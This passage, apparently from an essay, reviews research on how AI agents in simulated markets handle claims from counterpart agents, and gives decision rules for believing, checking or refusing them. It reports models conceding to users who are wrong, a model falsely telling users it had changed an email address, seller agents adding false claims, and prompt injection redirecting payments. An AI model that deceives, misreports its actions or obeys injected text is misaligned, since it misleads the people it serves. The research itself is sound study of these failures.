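The table compares the harness with the warning, again averaged over models and environments. The figures in the last column apply if good and malicious advisors are equally common.

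| Protection | Malicious advice | Good advice | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 91.1% | 60.9% |
| Warning | 48.7% | 75.5% | 62.1% |
| Harness | 66.9% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| No advisor at all | 71.2% | 71.2% | 71.2% |

The warning improves performance by 18 points when advice is malicious and reduces it by 16 when advice is good, so it mostly makes agents follow less advice of either kind. The harness offers a much better tradeoff, with a gain of 36 points and a loss of 17. But with an equal mix of good and malicious advisors, an agent with the harness does no better than one that never receives advice.

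Results with other values of τ suggest that the value estimates contain more information than the harness normally uses. With τ at 0.5, the agent in a one-decision task follows any advice whose estimated value is positive. In shopping and code merging, its average success rate on an equal mix of advice was 77%, compared with 71% at the researchers' usual setting and 67% with no advisor. In web navigation, the agent did badly with τ at 0.5, solving 46% of tasks under malicious advice and 33% under good advice. The models gave even the right next page an average value of only 0.05, probably because almost every page looked dangerous.

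The harness therefore depends on how well the model estimates values. In an additional test with Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the models were worse at recognising bad moves, and the simple warning protected them better than the harness did. The harness also has to give the model a definite action to evaluate, such as "buy listing C". The model would first have to connect a claim like "another buyer has offered 900" to a decision about price.

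### Beliefs that nobody asks the model to judge

In these experiments, the agent knows that it has received advice, but a false claim can also be something the speaker takes for granted. A listener who hears "Since the mechanic replaced both belts in March, you won't need another service until next year" is likely to respond to the point about next year's service and accept the claim about the belts without examining it. Linguists call this acceptance of background claims accommodation.

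Robinson and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Myra Cheng, Robert Hawkins and Dan Jurafsky that uses accommodation and a lack of epistemic vigilance to explain why language models fail to challenge users' harmful beliefs. On this explanation, a model may go along with a belief without ever treating it as a claim to check.

Models show a similar failure with medical questions. According to Mass General Brigham's *Large Language Models Prioritize Helpfulness Over Accuracy in Medical Contexts*, models overwhelmingly failed to challenge illogical medical requests even though they had the information to do so. GPT-4 consistently complied with requests that would produce false medical information. This is close to a pure case of a model that can evaluate a claim but doesn't, although the requests came from users seeking help rather than from sellers. Developers train models to help users, and a buyer's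 agent may or may not be as helpful to a counterpart agent.

### Correction or manipulation

A counterpart agent can also dispute a conclusion the buyer's agent has already reached. If the buyer's agent says it found no record of a service, the seller's agent may answer that the record is out of date, and it may be right. An agent that always backs down is easy to manipulate, but it has to back down sometimes for others to be able to correct its mistakes.

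Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, tested whether seven models could tell good advice from bad. They asked each model about 1,860 questions four times each, on subjects such as law, health, science and mathematics, and kept the questions it answered the same way every time. From these, they used up to 150 that the model got right and up to 150 that it got wrong. A simulated user then asked the model to change its right answers to wrong ones and its wrong answers to the correct ones.

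The user either simply disagreed, claimed expertise, repeated the demand or cited a textbook. The messages had the same form whether the user was right or wrong, except that the user cited a real textbook when right and an invented one when wrong. The user never reported the textbook's contents, and the model could not look it up.

Here a hit is a concession to a user who is right and a false alarm is a concession to one who is wrong, so a negative c means the model concedes readily in general. Each pair of percentages in the table shows how often the model conceded to users who were wrong, then to users who were right.

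| Model | Disagreement: wrong / right | d′ | c | Citation: wrong / right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 3% / 40% | 1.63 | 1.08 | 14% / 70% | 1.58 | 0.28 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% / 46% | 1.64 | 0.92 | 14% / 67% | 1.50 | 0.32 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 53% / 83% | 0.89 | −0.51 | 78% / 86% | 0.32 | −0.93 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 56% / 84% | 0.85 | −0.56 | 81% / 91% | 0.44 | −1.08 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 74% / 90% | 0.62 | −0.95 | 74% / 86% | 0.43 | −0.85 |
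| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% / 79% | 0.68 | −0.47 | 97% / 93% | −0.45 | −1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% / 99% | – | – | 96% / 98% | – | – |

Llama conceded so often that its scores for sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c) mean little. It gave up only 4% of its correct answers when the user merely asked it to double-check, so it wasn't just changing answers at random.

Llama accepted valid corrections most often and GPT-6 Luna Pro least often, but only the two GPT-6 models were good at telling valid corrections from invalid ones.

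Five of the seven models conceded more readily when a user cited a source than when the user simply disagreed, and citations made four models worse at telling users who were right from users who were wrong. DeepSeek gave up 97% of its correct answers when a user named a textbook that didn't exist. Stronger wording had much less effect. Only Ministral 14B conceded reliably more often as the wording grew stronger, and the GPT-6 models conceded less often.

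The user's messages contained no argument, so a model could do little except compare the proposed answer with what it knew. (A model that knew the textbooks might also have recognised the real ones.) The GPT-6 models' higher d′ therefore probably reflects knowledge of law or chemistry more than an ability to read people. That knowledge would not help with the rival bid, so even a model with a high d′ in this experiment might judge such a claim little better than chance.

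Models didn't always acknowledge that the user's message had changed their answer when the researchers asked them after each conversation. When Ministral 8B had abandoned a correct answer, it failed to credit the user's message 30.5% of the time, though the figure was under 10% for most models. Human coders often disagreed about how to classify these explanations, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, a principal who wants to know why an agent changed its position should read the messages as well as the agent's account.

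### When the evidence is in front of the agent

Basta and colleagues also tested the same models as customer-support agents. A user asked to change the email address on an account. The agents' instructions were to allow this only if the system reported that the user had passed a verification check, and to treat that report as authoritative. The user applied much the same kinds of pressure as before, whether or not the check had succeeded.

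Five of the seven models never changed an address without valid verification in 960 conversations each. These five included DeepSeek and Llama, which had abandoned most of their correct answers under pressure. The same five carried out at least 98% of the verified requests, so they weren't avoiding errors by refusing every request.

The two smallest models did worse. Ministral 3B sometimes changed an address without verification, mostly after the user claimed some kind of authority. Ministral 8B refused half of the verified requests, and in 20% of the conversations with valid verification it told the user it had made the change when it hadn't.

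In this task, the agents had a clear rule and a reliable report, which they lacked when defending an answer. A model that backs down in an argument may therefore still be dependable if its instructions specify exactly what evidence an action requires. But the task was an easy test of judgement, because the system had already done the checking and all 30 scenarios came from one template. A buyer's agent would more often have to decide for itself whether an invoice or a listing is good enough evidence.

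### Telling agents to change their minds only for evidence

In the question-answering experiment, Basta and colleagues also tried an instruction they call evidence-gated revision. It tells the model to treat insistence, repetition and claims of expertise as reasons to re-check an answer, not to change it. The model should change it only if a specific argument or fact holds up, or if the re-check no longer supports the original answer. If the user disagrees without giving a reason, the model should ask for one.

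The instruction mostly made models concede less to everyone, though it sounds like a fair description of vigilance. The table shows the results when the user claimed expertise, for the three models the researchers tested with it.

| Model | Instruction | Concedes to wrong user | Concedes to right user | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | None | 7% | 61% | 1.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Evidence only | 1% | 32% | 1.86 | 1.40 |
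| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 97% | 99% | 0.23 | −2.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Evidence only | 11% | 38% | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Ministral 3 3B | None | 62% | 88% | 0.84 | −0.72 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Evidence only | 78% | 87% | 0.33 | −0.93 |

With the instruction, GPT-6 Luna gave up fewer correct answers but also accepted only about half as many valid corrections. Its small rise in d′ was well within the margin of error, and its d′ fell under plain disagreement. Llama improved, though partly because it had previously conceded to nearly everyone, which made its earlier d′ hard to measure. The instruction did not help Ministral 3B.

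The design of the experiment explains much of this. The instruction was to sort messages by whether they contained evidence, but none did, whether the user was right or wrong. A model that followed the instruction therefore had less reason to concede to either kind of user. Re-checking its answer was unlikely to change it, because the researchers had kept only questions on which the model had given the same answer four times. The model could also ask for a reason, but the simulated user never answered such questions.

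When Markowitz and Levine gave models theories of deception, the models' bias also shifted far more than their accuracy. A fairer test of telling a model to revise its answer only when given evidence would have some users offer a sound argument and others a faulty one. The instruction might then raise d′, provided that the model could tell the sound arguments from the faulty ones.

### False credentials in simulated markets

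Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested buying agents in an environment that Microsoft built. Customers' agents searched for Mexican restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and paid for an order. Some businesses added deceptive text to their descriptions:

- false credentials, such as a listing in the Michelin Guide or a nomination for a James Beard award
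- invented reviews and a claim to have 50,000 satisfied customers
- warnings about food poisoning at competitors
- prompt injection, which is text written to look like instructions to the model that reads it

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, though a strong prompt injection sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable, and prompt injection often redirected all their payments to the deceptive business. False credentials and invented reviews also won extra payments from the two small models.

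This doesn't show that the stronger models recognised the credentials as false. The customers wanted particular dishes and amenities at a low price, so even a real award was irrelevant to their order. No business in the test had a genuine award, so a model that ignored all credentials would do as well as one that could tell real ones from false ones. A dealer's certificate might be worth paying for in the workshop's case, and ignoring it would then be a mistake.

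The same agents often failed to compare offers. All the models chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. An agent that accepts the first satisfactory offer may never notice that another seller's price or description makes that offer look doubtful.

In *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), twelve agents sold used cars to twelve others. One deceiver controlled up to nine of the sellers and advertised poor cars as better ones. Buyers saw a few listings at a time, each with a description, a price and the seller's reputation, based on earlier buyers' reviews. When the reputation of one of the deceiver's sellers fell below 0.3, the deceiver replaced that seller with a new one that started at 0.8.

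When nine of the twelve sellers were deceptive, the deceiver took between 10% and 17% of the revenue, so the buyers avoided most of the bad listings. They could have avoided more by using reputations consistently, since honest sellers kept nearly perfect scores while deceptive ones fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. Karten and colleagues report that the buyers did not use this difference systematically.

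A more sceptical prompt told buyers to compare the price with the claimed quality, check whether the seller's reputation fitted the description, and look for patterns across listings. In a market with six deceptive sellers, it reduced the deceiver's share of revenue by about 30%, and buyers traded about as much as before. The warning in Robinson and colleagues' experiment had made agents lose the benefit of good advice. This prompt may have worked better because it told buyers which evidence to use, and because reputation separated most honest sellers from dishonest ones. There were only three runs per condition, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

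Evaluating claims helps only as long as honest and dishonest sellers write different things. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built markets of ten real software tools each, using tools that fetch data from Amazon and Instagram. They ran every tool beforehand, so they knew which questions each could answer. Seller agents then rewrote the tools' descriptions over many rounds, solely to get their tools chosen more often. Buyer agents saw only the descriptions.

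Sellers running on each of the five models tested added claims, including claims about data that their tools usually failed to return. With four of the models, the exaggeration was mild and buyers still chose capable tools. Sellers running on the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, listed many kinds of data missing from the sample output they were shown, and copied the wording of the most popular tools.

The descriptions became so alike that buyers began choosing tools by their position in the list. On Amazon, the share of questions for which buyers picked a working tool fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from choosing at random. On Instagram, it fell from 77% to 40%.

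The buyers ran on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both much stronger than the models that had fallen for false credentials in Microsoft's market. They had chosen well from the vendors' original descriptions, and their abilities hadn't changed. By the end, they could no longer tell the tools apart by reading carefully, but running the tools on a few test questions would have shown the difference.

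## How much suspicion is worth its cost

Checking a claim takes time and money, whether an agent runs a tool on test questions or asks a mechanic for a service record. An agent that checked every claim would spend much of that effort on honest counterparts, but one that checked nothing would sometimes pay for a service that never happened. How suspicious an agent should be depends on how often the claims it receives are false and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

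### What a verdict of "lie" adds

Suppose that one claim in ten is a lie, and that the buyer's agent judges claims by demeanour about as well as the average person in Bond and DePaulo's data, who flags 47% of lies and 39% of truths. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged claim is a lie is:

(0.1 × 0.47) ÷ (0.1 × 0.47 + 0.9 × 0.39) ≈ 12%

The judge flags 47% of lies and 39% of truths, so a flag multiplies the odds of a lie by only 1.2 (0.47 ÷ 0.39). If the chance of a lie was 10% beforehand, a flag raises it to 12%, and a verdict of "truth" lowers it to about 9%.

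If a much better judge were right about 75% of lies and 75% of truths, a flag from that judge would raise the chance that a claim is a lie to 25%, about as much as a flag from the average text classifier. Three out of four flagged claims would still be true. The 75% figure is an assumption, not a finding about demeanour.

### Believe, check or refuse

The buyer's agent can believe a claim, refuse to act on it, or check it. Let *p* be the chance that the claim is false, *L* the loss from acting on a false claim, *G* the gain lost by refusing a true one, and *k* the cost of a check that settles the question. Compared with an agent that always knew the truth, the average cost of each choice is:

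- believe: *pL*
- refuse: (1 − *p*)*G*
- check: *k*

An agent should accept, refuse or check a claim depending on which has the lowest expected cost. Suppose a seller's agent tells a workshop's agent that a machine was serviced in March. One such claim in ten is false, and a false one would leave the workshop with a repair bill of 1,000. The seller's agent also says that the machine comes with a toolkit. Sellers get this wrong only once in a hundred times, and a new toolkit costs 100. For either claim, refusing it when it is true loses the workshop 50, and checking it costs 5. The workshop's agent should therefore check the service claim, because accepting it would lose 100 on average and refusing it 45. It should accept the toolkit claim unchecked, because that would lose only 1 on average.

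| Choice | Service claim (*p* = 0.1, *L* = 1,000) | Toolkit claim (*p* = 0.01, *L* = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Believe | 100 | 1 |
| Refuse | 45 | 49.50 |
| Check | 5 | 5 |

The agent should check the service claim and believe the toolkit claim, although both come from the same seller in the same negotiation. *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* summarises truth-default theory as the view that believing others does more good than occasional deception does harm. That may be true of everyday conversation, where most claims resemble the one about the toolkit, but it is false for the service claim.

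The agent needs only a rough estimate of *p*. Checking is better than believing when *p* is above *k* ÷ *L*, and better than refusing when *p* is below 1 − *k* ÷ *G*. With these figures, the agent should check service claims if between 0.5% and 90% of them are false, and toolkit claims if between 5% and 90% are.

These limits also show how strong a trigger has to be, which Levine's theory leaves open. To justify checking the toolkit claim, a trigger must raise the chance that it is false from 1% to more than 5%, so it must be at least five times as common with false claims as with true ones. A demeanour verdict is only 1.2 times as common, and a verdict from the assumed 75% judge is only 3 times as common, so neither justifies a check. A photograph of the machine with an empty toolbox might be enough.

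When no check is available, the agent should refuse if *p* is above *G* ÷ (*L* + *G*), which for the service claim is 50 ÷ 1,050, or about 4.8%. It should therefore refuse even though nine out of ten service claims are true. Johnson (2013) calls this principle error management: when the chances are uncertain and one error would do more harm than the other, it can be better to lean towards the less harmful one. A smoke alarm that goes off too easily is an example, because a false alarm does much less harm than an undetected fire.

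Judging demeanour doesn't help here. Whether the verdict is "lie" or "truth", the chance that the service claim is false stays above 4.8%, so the agent should refuse either way. Following the verdicts would lead to an average loss of about 71 per claim, compared with 45 for refusing every claim. Following the 75% judge would lead to an average loss of about 36, so a judge that good would be worth following when the agent has no other evidence.

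### When the check can be wrong

Few checks settle a question completely. If a check exposes a share *s* of false claims and wrongly rejects a share *f* of true ones, an agent that acts on the result pays, on average:

*k* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fG*

With the error rates assumed earlier, checking the mechanic's records catches 95% of false service claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. The cost of checking rises from 5 to 12.25, still much less than 45. Checking is now cheapest when about 0.8–44% of claims are false, instead of 0.5–90%. The upper limit changes most because more false claims get past the check when many claims are false, and each one costs 1,000.

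But suppose the mechanic is a friend of the seller and exposes only half of the false claims. Acting on the mechanic's answer then costs about 57, more than refusing outright. Even if the mechanic confirms the service, the chance that the claim is false is about 5.5%, which is high enough that the agent should refuse. The agent should therefore refuse regardless of the mechanic's answer, and the fee of 5 is wasted. A more expensive check from an independent source can therefore be the better choice.

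The value of *k* should include more than the fee, because a buyer may lose a good machine while waiting for an answer. If a bill of 1,000 could put the workshop out of business, *L* should be higher than that.

### Incentives as evidence of lying

Applying the rule requires a value for *p*, and the seller's interests are an obvious basis for estimating it. The best evidence that incentives can reveal lies comes from three experiments in *Overlooking the Obvious* (Bond, Howard and colleagues, 2013), including the one that posed a problem for Street's account.

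Each speaker was a student who first spent 15 minutes watching a clock, which students found boring. Another student then asked the speaker to describe a favourite or least favourite school course. Some speakers would have to watch the clock for another 15 minutes if they said they liked the course, but could leave straight away with full credit if they said they disliked it. For the rest, it was the reverse. All 32 speakers said whatever let them leave, so 16 lied and 16 told the truth.

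Other students then judged recordings of the instructions, the speakers, or both.

| What the judges saw | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Instructions only | 97% |
| Speaker only, with sound | 58% |
| Speaker only, silent | 51% |
| Instructions, then speaker with sound | 99% |
| Instructions, then silent speaker | 76% |

Silent video is useless on its own, and adding it to the instructions reduced accuracy by 21 percentage points. In signal detection terms, d′ fell from about 3.9 to about 1.5.

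The judges called 29% of the honest speakers liars and believed only 18% of the liars, so they were not simply expecting people to be honest in spite of the incentive. Bond and colleagues also doubt that useless information merely diluted the useful kind, because judges did not lose accuracy when the video had sound. They conclude that people find non-verbal signs of lying so appealing that they let those signs override better evidence.

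Sound may have protected the judges for the simpler reason that it let them compare the speaker's statement with a known fact. The instructions mentioned whether the course was the speaker's favourite, so a judge who heard the speaker complain about a favourite course could recognise the lie. With the sound off, judges could not do this, though they could still have relied on the incentive and ignored the video.

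People also neglect base rates. Bond and colleagues describe an experiment by Schul and others in which judges were told beforehand that at most a third of the events they would judge were deceptive. Calling every event truthful would have given at least 67% accuracy, but the judges called many events deceptive and scored below 60%.

### What a seller's incentive can show

The buyer's agent can't expect anything near 97% accuracy from judging honesty by the seller's incentives. In the experiment, every speaker did what the incentive favoured, which the researchers say is probably uncommon in real life. The judges also knew which course was the favourite, so they could work out whether the rewarded statement would be a lie. The buyer's agent knows that the seller would like it to believe there is a rival bid, but it doesn't know whether there is one.

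Bond and colleagues give the example of a murder defendant who denies the crime. Guilty and innocent defendants both have a strong motive to deny it, so the motive doesn't show whether the defendant is lying. Likewise, a seller has as much reason to mention a rival bid when it is real as when it is made up.

Incentives can still help to estimate *p*, if the agent also knows how often such claims would be true. Let *q* be the share of sellers who really have another buyer, and *m* the share of the remaining sellers who would invent one. If every seller with a real bid mentions it, then among sellers who claim a rival bid:

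*p* = (1 − *q*)*m* ÷ [*q* + (1 − *q*)*m*]

Suppose that 30% of sellers have another buyer and say so. If a tenth of the rest invent one, 19% of the claims are false. If half of them do, 54% are false, and if all of them do, 70% are. In that last case the claim is worthless as evidence, because every seller makes it. But if 90% of sellers have had their machine serviced and say so, no more than 10% of service claims can be false, even if every other seller lies. An incentive to lie therefore matters most when few sellers could make the claim truthfully.

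The buyer's best choice can depend on *m*. Suppose the machine is worth 950 to the workshop, which has offered 850 and would have to pay 910 to beat a real bid of 900. Raising the offer wastes 60 if the seller would have accepted 850, and refusing to raise it loses a gain of 40 if the bid is real. If the buyer can't check whether the bid is real, it should raise its offer only if *p* is below 40 ÷ (60 + 40), or 40%. With *q* at 30%, *p* is below 40% only if fewer than about 29% of sellers without another buyer would invent one. The buyer can't tell whether the share is below 29% just from knowing that sellers profit from the lie.

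Records of similar sellers could help a buyer decide how suspicious to be. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated markets in which language models wrote product listings and could add claims beyond the attributes they had seen. When instructions pressed the models to win sales or match rivals, between 63% and 80% of the added claims were false, even though the models were also told to be honest. False claims were negligible when a merchant's product differed from its rivals'. The four models are no longer recent, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. But a buyer can often see whether a seller has close competitors, and that may predict false claims better than the seller's general wish to make money.

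Listeners who know that a speaker has a motive to lie don't always allow for it. In *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings*, a study of how people judged statements about sexual harassment, those who learned of a possible motive to lie generally believed the speaker less, but not when the statement was of high quality. Language models can write a detailed, well-organised account of a service whether or not the service was provided, so a buyer's agent should stay just as wary of a seller's motives when the seller's account is well written.

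### What general suspicion costs

Defenders of believing by default can accept all these calculations and still object to general suspicion. If one service claim in ten is false, a buyer who refuses them all gives up nine honest deals to avoid one bad one. Sperber (2001), though a leading critic of default trust, makes the same point in *An evolutionary perspective on testimony and argumentation*. A listener who never believes anyone can't be misled, but also can't benefit from what honest speakers know.

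Michaelian describes the tradeoff in terms of reliability (the share of a listener's beliefs that are true) and power (the amount of true information the listener gains). Believing by default slightly lowers reliability but greatly increases power. Occasional checks can recover some of the lost reliability.

Honest sellers also lose sales when every small discrepancy raises suspicion. Yang and colleagues compared ways for a marketplace to lower a seller's rating after complaints, some of which satisfied customers make by mistake. Penalties that made no allowance for such mistakes cost honest sellers between 4% and 11% of their sales. A penalty that applied only to complaints beyond the normal rate of mistakes cost them nothing and still reduced the sales of sellers who lied. A buyer's agent could make the same allowance for minor inconsistencies.

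### When sellers know the buyer's rule

Vigilance theorists answer that *p* isn't fixed, although the rule above and Park and Levine's model both treat it as given. Sellers may lie more once they know that nobody checks. Sperber argues that speakers who realise that listeners always trust them no longer have to fear detection, so a policy of believing everyone would work less well once speakers noticed it.

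In the toolkit example, with *p* at 1%, the buyer should believe every claim and never pay for a check. Suppose a seller who lies gains 50 if the buyer doesn't check and loses 200 in future business if the buyer does. Lying to a buyer who never checks is therefore always profitable. As sellers learn this, *p* rises, and once it passes 5%, the buyer does better to check every claim at a cost of 5 each. Sellers then stop lying, which again gives the buyer reason not to check.

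Checking claims at random avoids this cycle. The seller's possible loss from lying is four times the possible gain, as in the earlier example of the false service record, so checking slightly more than one claim in five makes honesty the better policy for the seller. These checks cost the buyer about 1 per claim on average, which is much less than the cost of checking every claim after lying has become common, even if they look wasteful while few claims are false.

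Random checks can't prevent honest mistakes, which are part of *p* and may be most of it. They also won't deter a seller who doesn't know about them or who loses nothing when caught lying. Much of the benefit goes to other buyers, so a single buyer has little reason to pay for the checks. A marketplace that serves many buyers is better placed to do so.

A theoretical model suggests that suspicion can deter lies even if the listener is no better at recognising them. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (2018) analyses a game in which an imperfect detector sometimes exposes a lying sender. For some starting probabilities, senders are more honest when the detector is aggressive (quick to raise an alarm) than when it is conservative. Lowering the threshold for calling something a lie could therefore reduce lying, as well as trading missed lies for false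 alarms. The result assumes that senders know how the detector works and respond optimally, and real counterparts may do neither.

### What evidence would decide between them

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found that a market with cheap enforcement had less deception and more trade. Buyers and sellers all ran on GPT-4o, an old model. Sellers earned 6 per unit for selling a poor product as a good one, compared with 4 for selling a good product honestly. In one market, buyers could only leave ratings. In the other, sellers could also back a claim of high quality with a deposit of 8. A buyer could pay 1 to challenge the claim, and the seller lost the deposit if the claim proved false.

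Over five runs of each market, the average number of misrepresented sales was 45.8 with ratings alone and 14.0 when sellers could post deposits. Total sales were also higher with deposits, at 462 compared with 357. These results favour the vigilance account, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from sellers' fear of a challenge, because the deposits also compensated buyers and showed them before the sale which sellers would stand behind their claims. In a further test where sellers exchanged messages and faced a price war, misrepresented sales were almost as common with deposits (8.0) as without them (9.8).

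Yang and colleagues came closer to testing whether sellers respond to penalties for lying. Some of their merchants could lie without consequences, while others had lower ratings and sales after customers complained. The penalty alone made almost no difference to how much they lied. False claims fell sharply only when merchants also received a note, just after their rating dropped, telling them to reconsider what might have caused the drop. The note didn't mention honesty, and a general note sent at the same moments had no effect. In the version where merchants remembered the lesson, the share of added claims that were false fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two.

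These merchants responded to the cost of lying only when something drew their attention to it. Similar agents might therefore respond little to occasional checks, but they might also be slow to exploit a buyer who believes everything.

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether AI agents lie more when their reports are checked less often. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) varies the share of agents' reports that an auditor checks from 5% to 100%, and shows that payments to agents become more erratic as checks become rarer. But because it uses the same reports at every rate, it can't show whether agents would lie more.

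A better test would have the same seller agents trade repeatedly with buyers who believe everything, buyers who check a random fifth of claims, and buyers who refuse any claim without proof. The penalty for a discovered lie would stay the same throughout, and half the sellers would learn their buyer's rule in advance. Researchers would record the share of false claims, the number of honest deals completed and the buyers' losses.

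If sellers who knew that a buyer believed everything still rarely lied, the case for believing by default would be much stronger. If they lied often to that buyer but rarely to the one who made random checks, even in claims that nobody checked, vigilance would explain much of the sellers' honesty. If this difference appeared only among sellers who knew the buyer's rule, buyers would have to announce their checks for them to work. The researchers would also have to compare each false claim with the seller's own file to avoid counting mistakes as lies.

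## Which human findings hold between AI agents

Random checks deter a seller from lying only if buyers can recognise that seller the next time. People usually can recognise each other, because changing one's face is hard and changing one's name is inconvenient, but a company can rename an AI agent in seconds. Research on human deception relies on many such assumptions about people, so a designer who wants to use a finding has to work out which assumptions it depends on and whether they also hold for agents.

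### Reputation without a lasting identity

Michaelian and Sperber both think that the fear of losing a good reputation discourages lying. It can discourage lying because the person who decides to lie is the same person others later refuse to believe.

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, argue that identity systems designed for people don't fit agents. Anyone who has a model's files can run as many copies as they like, and many agents remember nothing from one session to the next. The same model can also respond differently to the same input, so its behaviour can't serve as a fingerprint. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four things that people may mean by an agent's identity:

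- the model, meaning the trained network itself
- the agent, meaning a model with particular instructions, tools and credentials
- the workload, meaning one running copy of that agent
- the delegated authority, meaning what a person or company has allowed it to do

The people who write the standards haven't settled what an AI agent's bad reputation should attach to. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that participants at a recent Internet Engineering Task Force meeting discussed how loosely existing standards separate a piece of software from one running instance of it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the US government cybersecurity centre NCCoE, lists as an open question whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task.

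In the earlier example, a false service record earned the seller 100 or, if the buyer found out, cost 400 in lost business, so lying paid only if the chance of discovery, *p*, was below 20%. Suppose the seller can abandon its name and set up a new one for 30. Discovery then costs the seller at most 30, and lying pays if:

100 × (1 − *p*) > 30 × *p*

This is true whenever *p* is below about 77%. Buyers can make new names less useful by distrusting newcomers, but that also hurts honest newcomers. In the *Agent Bazaar* market, by contrast, a deceptive seller who came back under a new name started with a much better reputation than the one it had lost.

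An agent's record can also become misleading because its owner can change its instructions overnight without changing its name. Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal to compute a short code from the model's parameters and software version and write it into the agent's identity document, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. This would reveal a new model, but not new instructions given to the same model.

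Copying does have one advantage for buyers. If a thousand copies run with the same instructions, the behaviour of one is good evidence about the others, which is rarely true of two people. But buyers have to know that the copies are related, and they have to share what they learn with each other. Otherwise, a hundred sellers that look unconnected could all be running on the same instructions to deceive.

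It is better to attach a reputation to the company behind an agent than to the agent itself, since a company is harder to replace than a program and a court can make it pay. McConvey (2026), in *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent*, reports on a proposal to identify that company by its legal entity identifier, a code that already identifies firms in financial transactions. But Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for programs. NIST, the US standards agency, explains in *Back to the Future* that anyone who obtains such a key can use it, so the key doesn't prove who sent a request. The agency recommends giving each agent its own identifier and tying that identifier to the user or system that operates the agent.

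### What a signature proves

A digital signature can establish who sent a message. The sender computes it from the message and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that exact text.

Sporny, Longley and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0*, the web's standard for signed credentials, define three roles: an issuer, a holder and a verifier. The seller's dealer certificate would work like this:

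1. The certifying body, as issuer, signs a statement that the seller is a certified dealer and gives it to the seller, who becomes the holder.
2. The seller's agent presents the statement to the buyer's agent, which is the verifier.
3. The buyer's agent checks the signature with the certifying body's public key and confirms that the certificate is still current.
4. The buyer's agent decides whether to trust this issuer on this subject, and whether the certificate covers the machine for sale.

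The first three steps are the same for every credential, but the standard leaves the fourth to the verifier. According to the standard, "Verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein." For example, a signature is still valid if the certifying body was careless in checking the claims.

The certificate still helps, because the buyer's agent now relies on a body with nothing to gain from the sale. A signature is much less useful for verifying the rival bid, because if the seller's agent signs the sentence "Another buyer has offered 900", the signature proves only that the seller's agent sent it.

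Under A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, many agents introduce themselves with an Agent Card, a file that lists their name, skills and login requirements. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the agent's operator writes the card and no third party vouches for it. The operator can sign the card, and the Agentic AI Foundation explains that the recipient then checks the signature with a key fetched from an address given with the signature. If the recipient has no other reason to trust that address, it is still relying on the operator to vouch for itself.

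An agent's identity doesn't show what it will do next. An agent may be correctly identified and then exceed its instructions, for example because someone has planted new ones in a page it reads. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore separates an agent's credential, which establishes who is acting and with what authority, from any claim about how reliable it is. When one agent delegates to a second, which delegates to a third, even the authority is hard to verify. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard for tracing such a chain back to the person or company that started it.

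Signatures can still encourage honesty, because a seller can't plausibly deny a message that its agent signed. If the agent claimed to have another bid and the buyer later learns there was none, the buyer can show the signed claim to the marketplace or a court. This restores some of the penalty that agents avoid by changing names, as long as the signature can be traced to a company with something to lose.

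Agents give up some of their users' privacy when they exchange information to establish trust. Flanagan worries that services could use this information to link a person's activities across many sites. An agent's request can reveal more than web browsing does, such as a medical condition or a job search that the person's employer doesn't know about. A seller who could link all of the workshop's agents might also work out how urgently the workshop needs a machine.

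### When three witnesses count as one

Corroboration from several witnesses is stronger because people who observe something separately are unlikely to make the same mistake. Three copies of one model may well do so, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

Suppose the buyer's agent has a scanned invoice that is as likely to be forged as genuine, and asks three other agents to judge it. Each is right 80% of the time. If they err independently and all three call the invoice genuine, the chance that it is genuine is:

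0.8³ ÷ (0.8³ + 0.2³) ≈ 98.5%

Now suppose the three are copies of one model. In a share *s* of cases, whatever decides one copy's verdict decides all three, and in the remaining cases they judge independently. The chance that all three call a genuine invoice genuine is *A*, and the chance that all three call a forged one genuine is *B*:

*A* = *s* × 0.8 + (1 − *s*) × 0.8³

*B* = *s* × 0.2 + (1 − *s*) × 0.2³

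When all three agents call the invoice genuine, the chance that they are right is *A* ÷ (*A* + *B*). Each independent verdict multiplies the odds by four, so we can convert that chance into an equivalent number of independent agents.

| Share of cases with a common verdict (*s*) | Chance that the invoice is genuine | Equivalent independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.5% | 3 |
| 0.1 | 95.2% | 2.2 |
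| 0.5 | 86.3% | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 81.0% | 1.05 |

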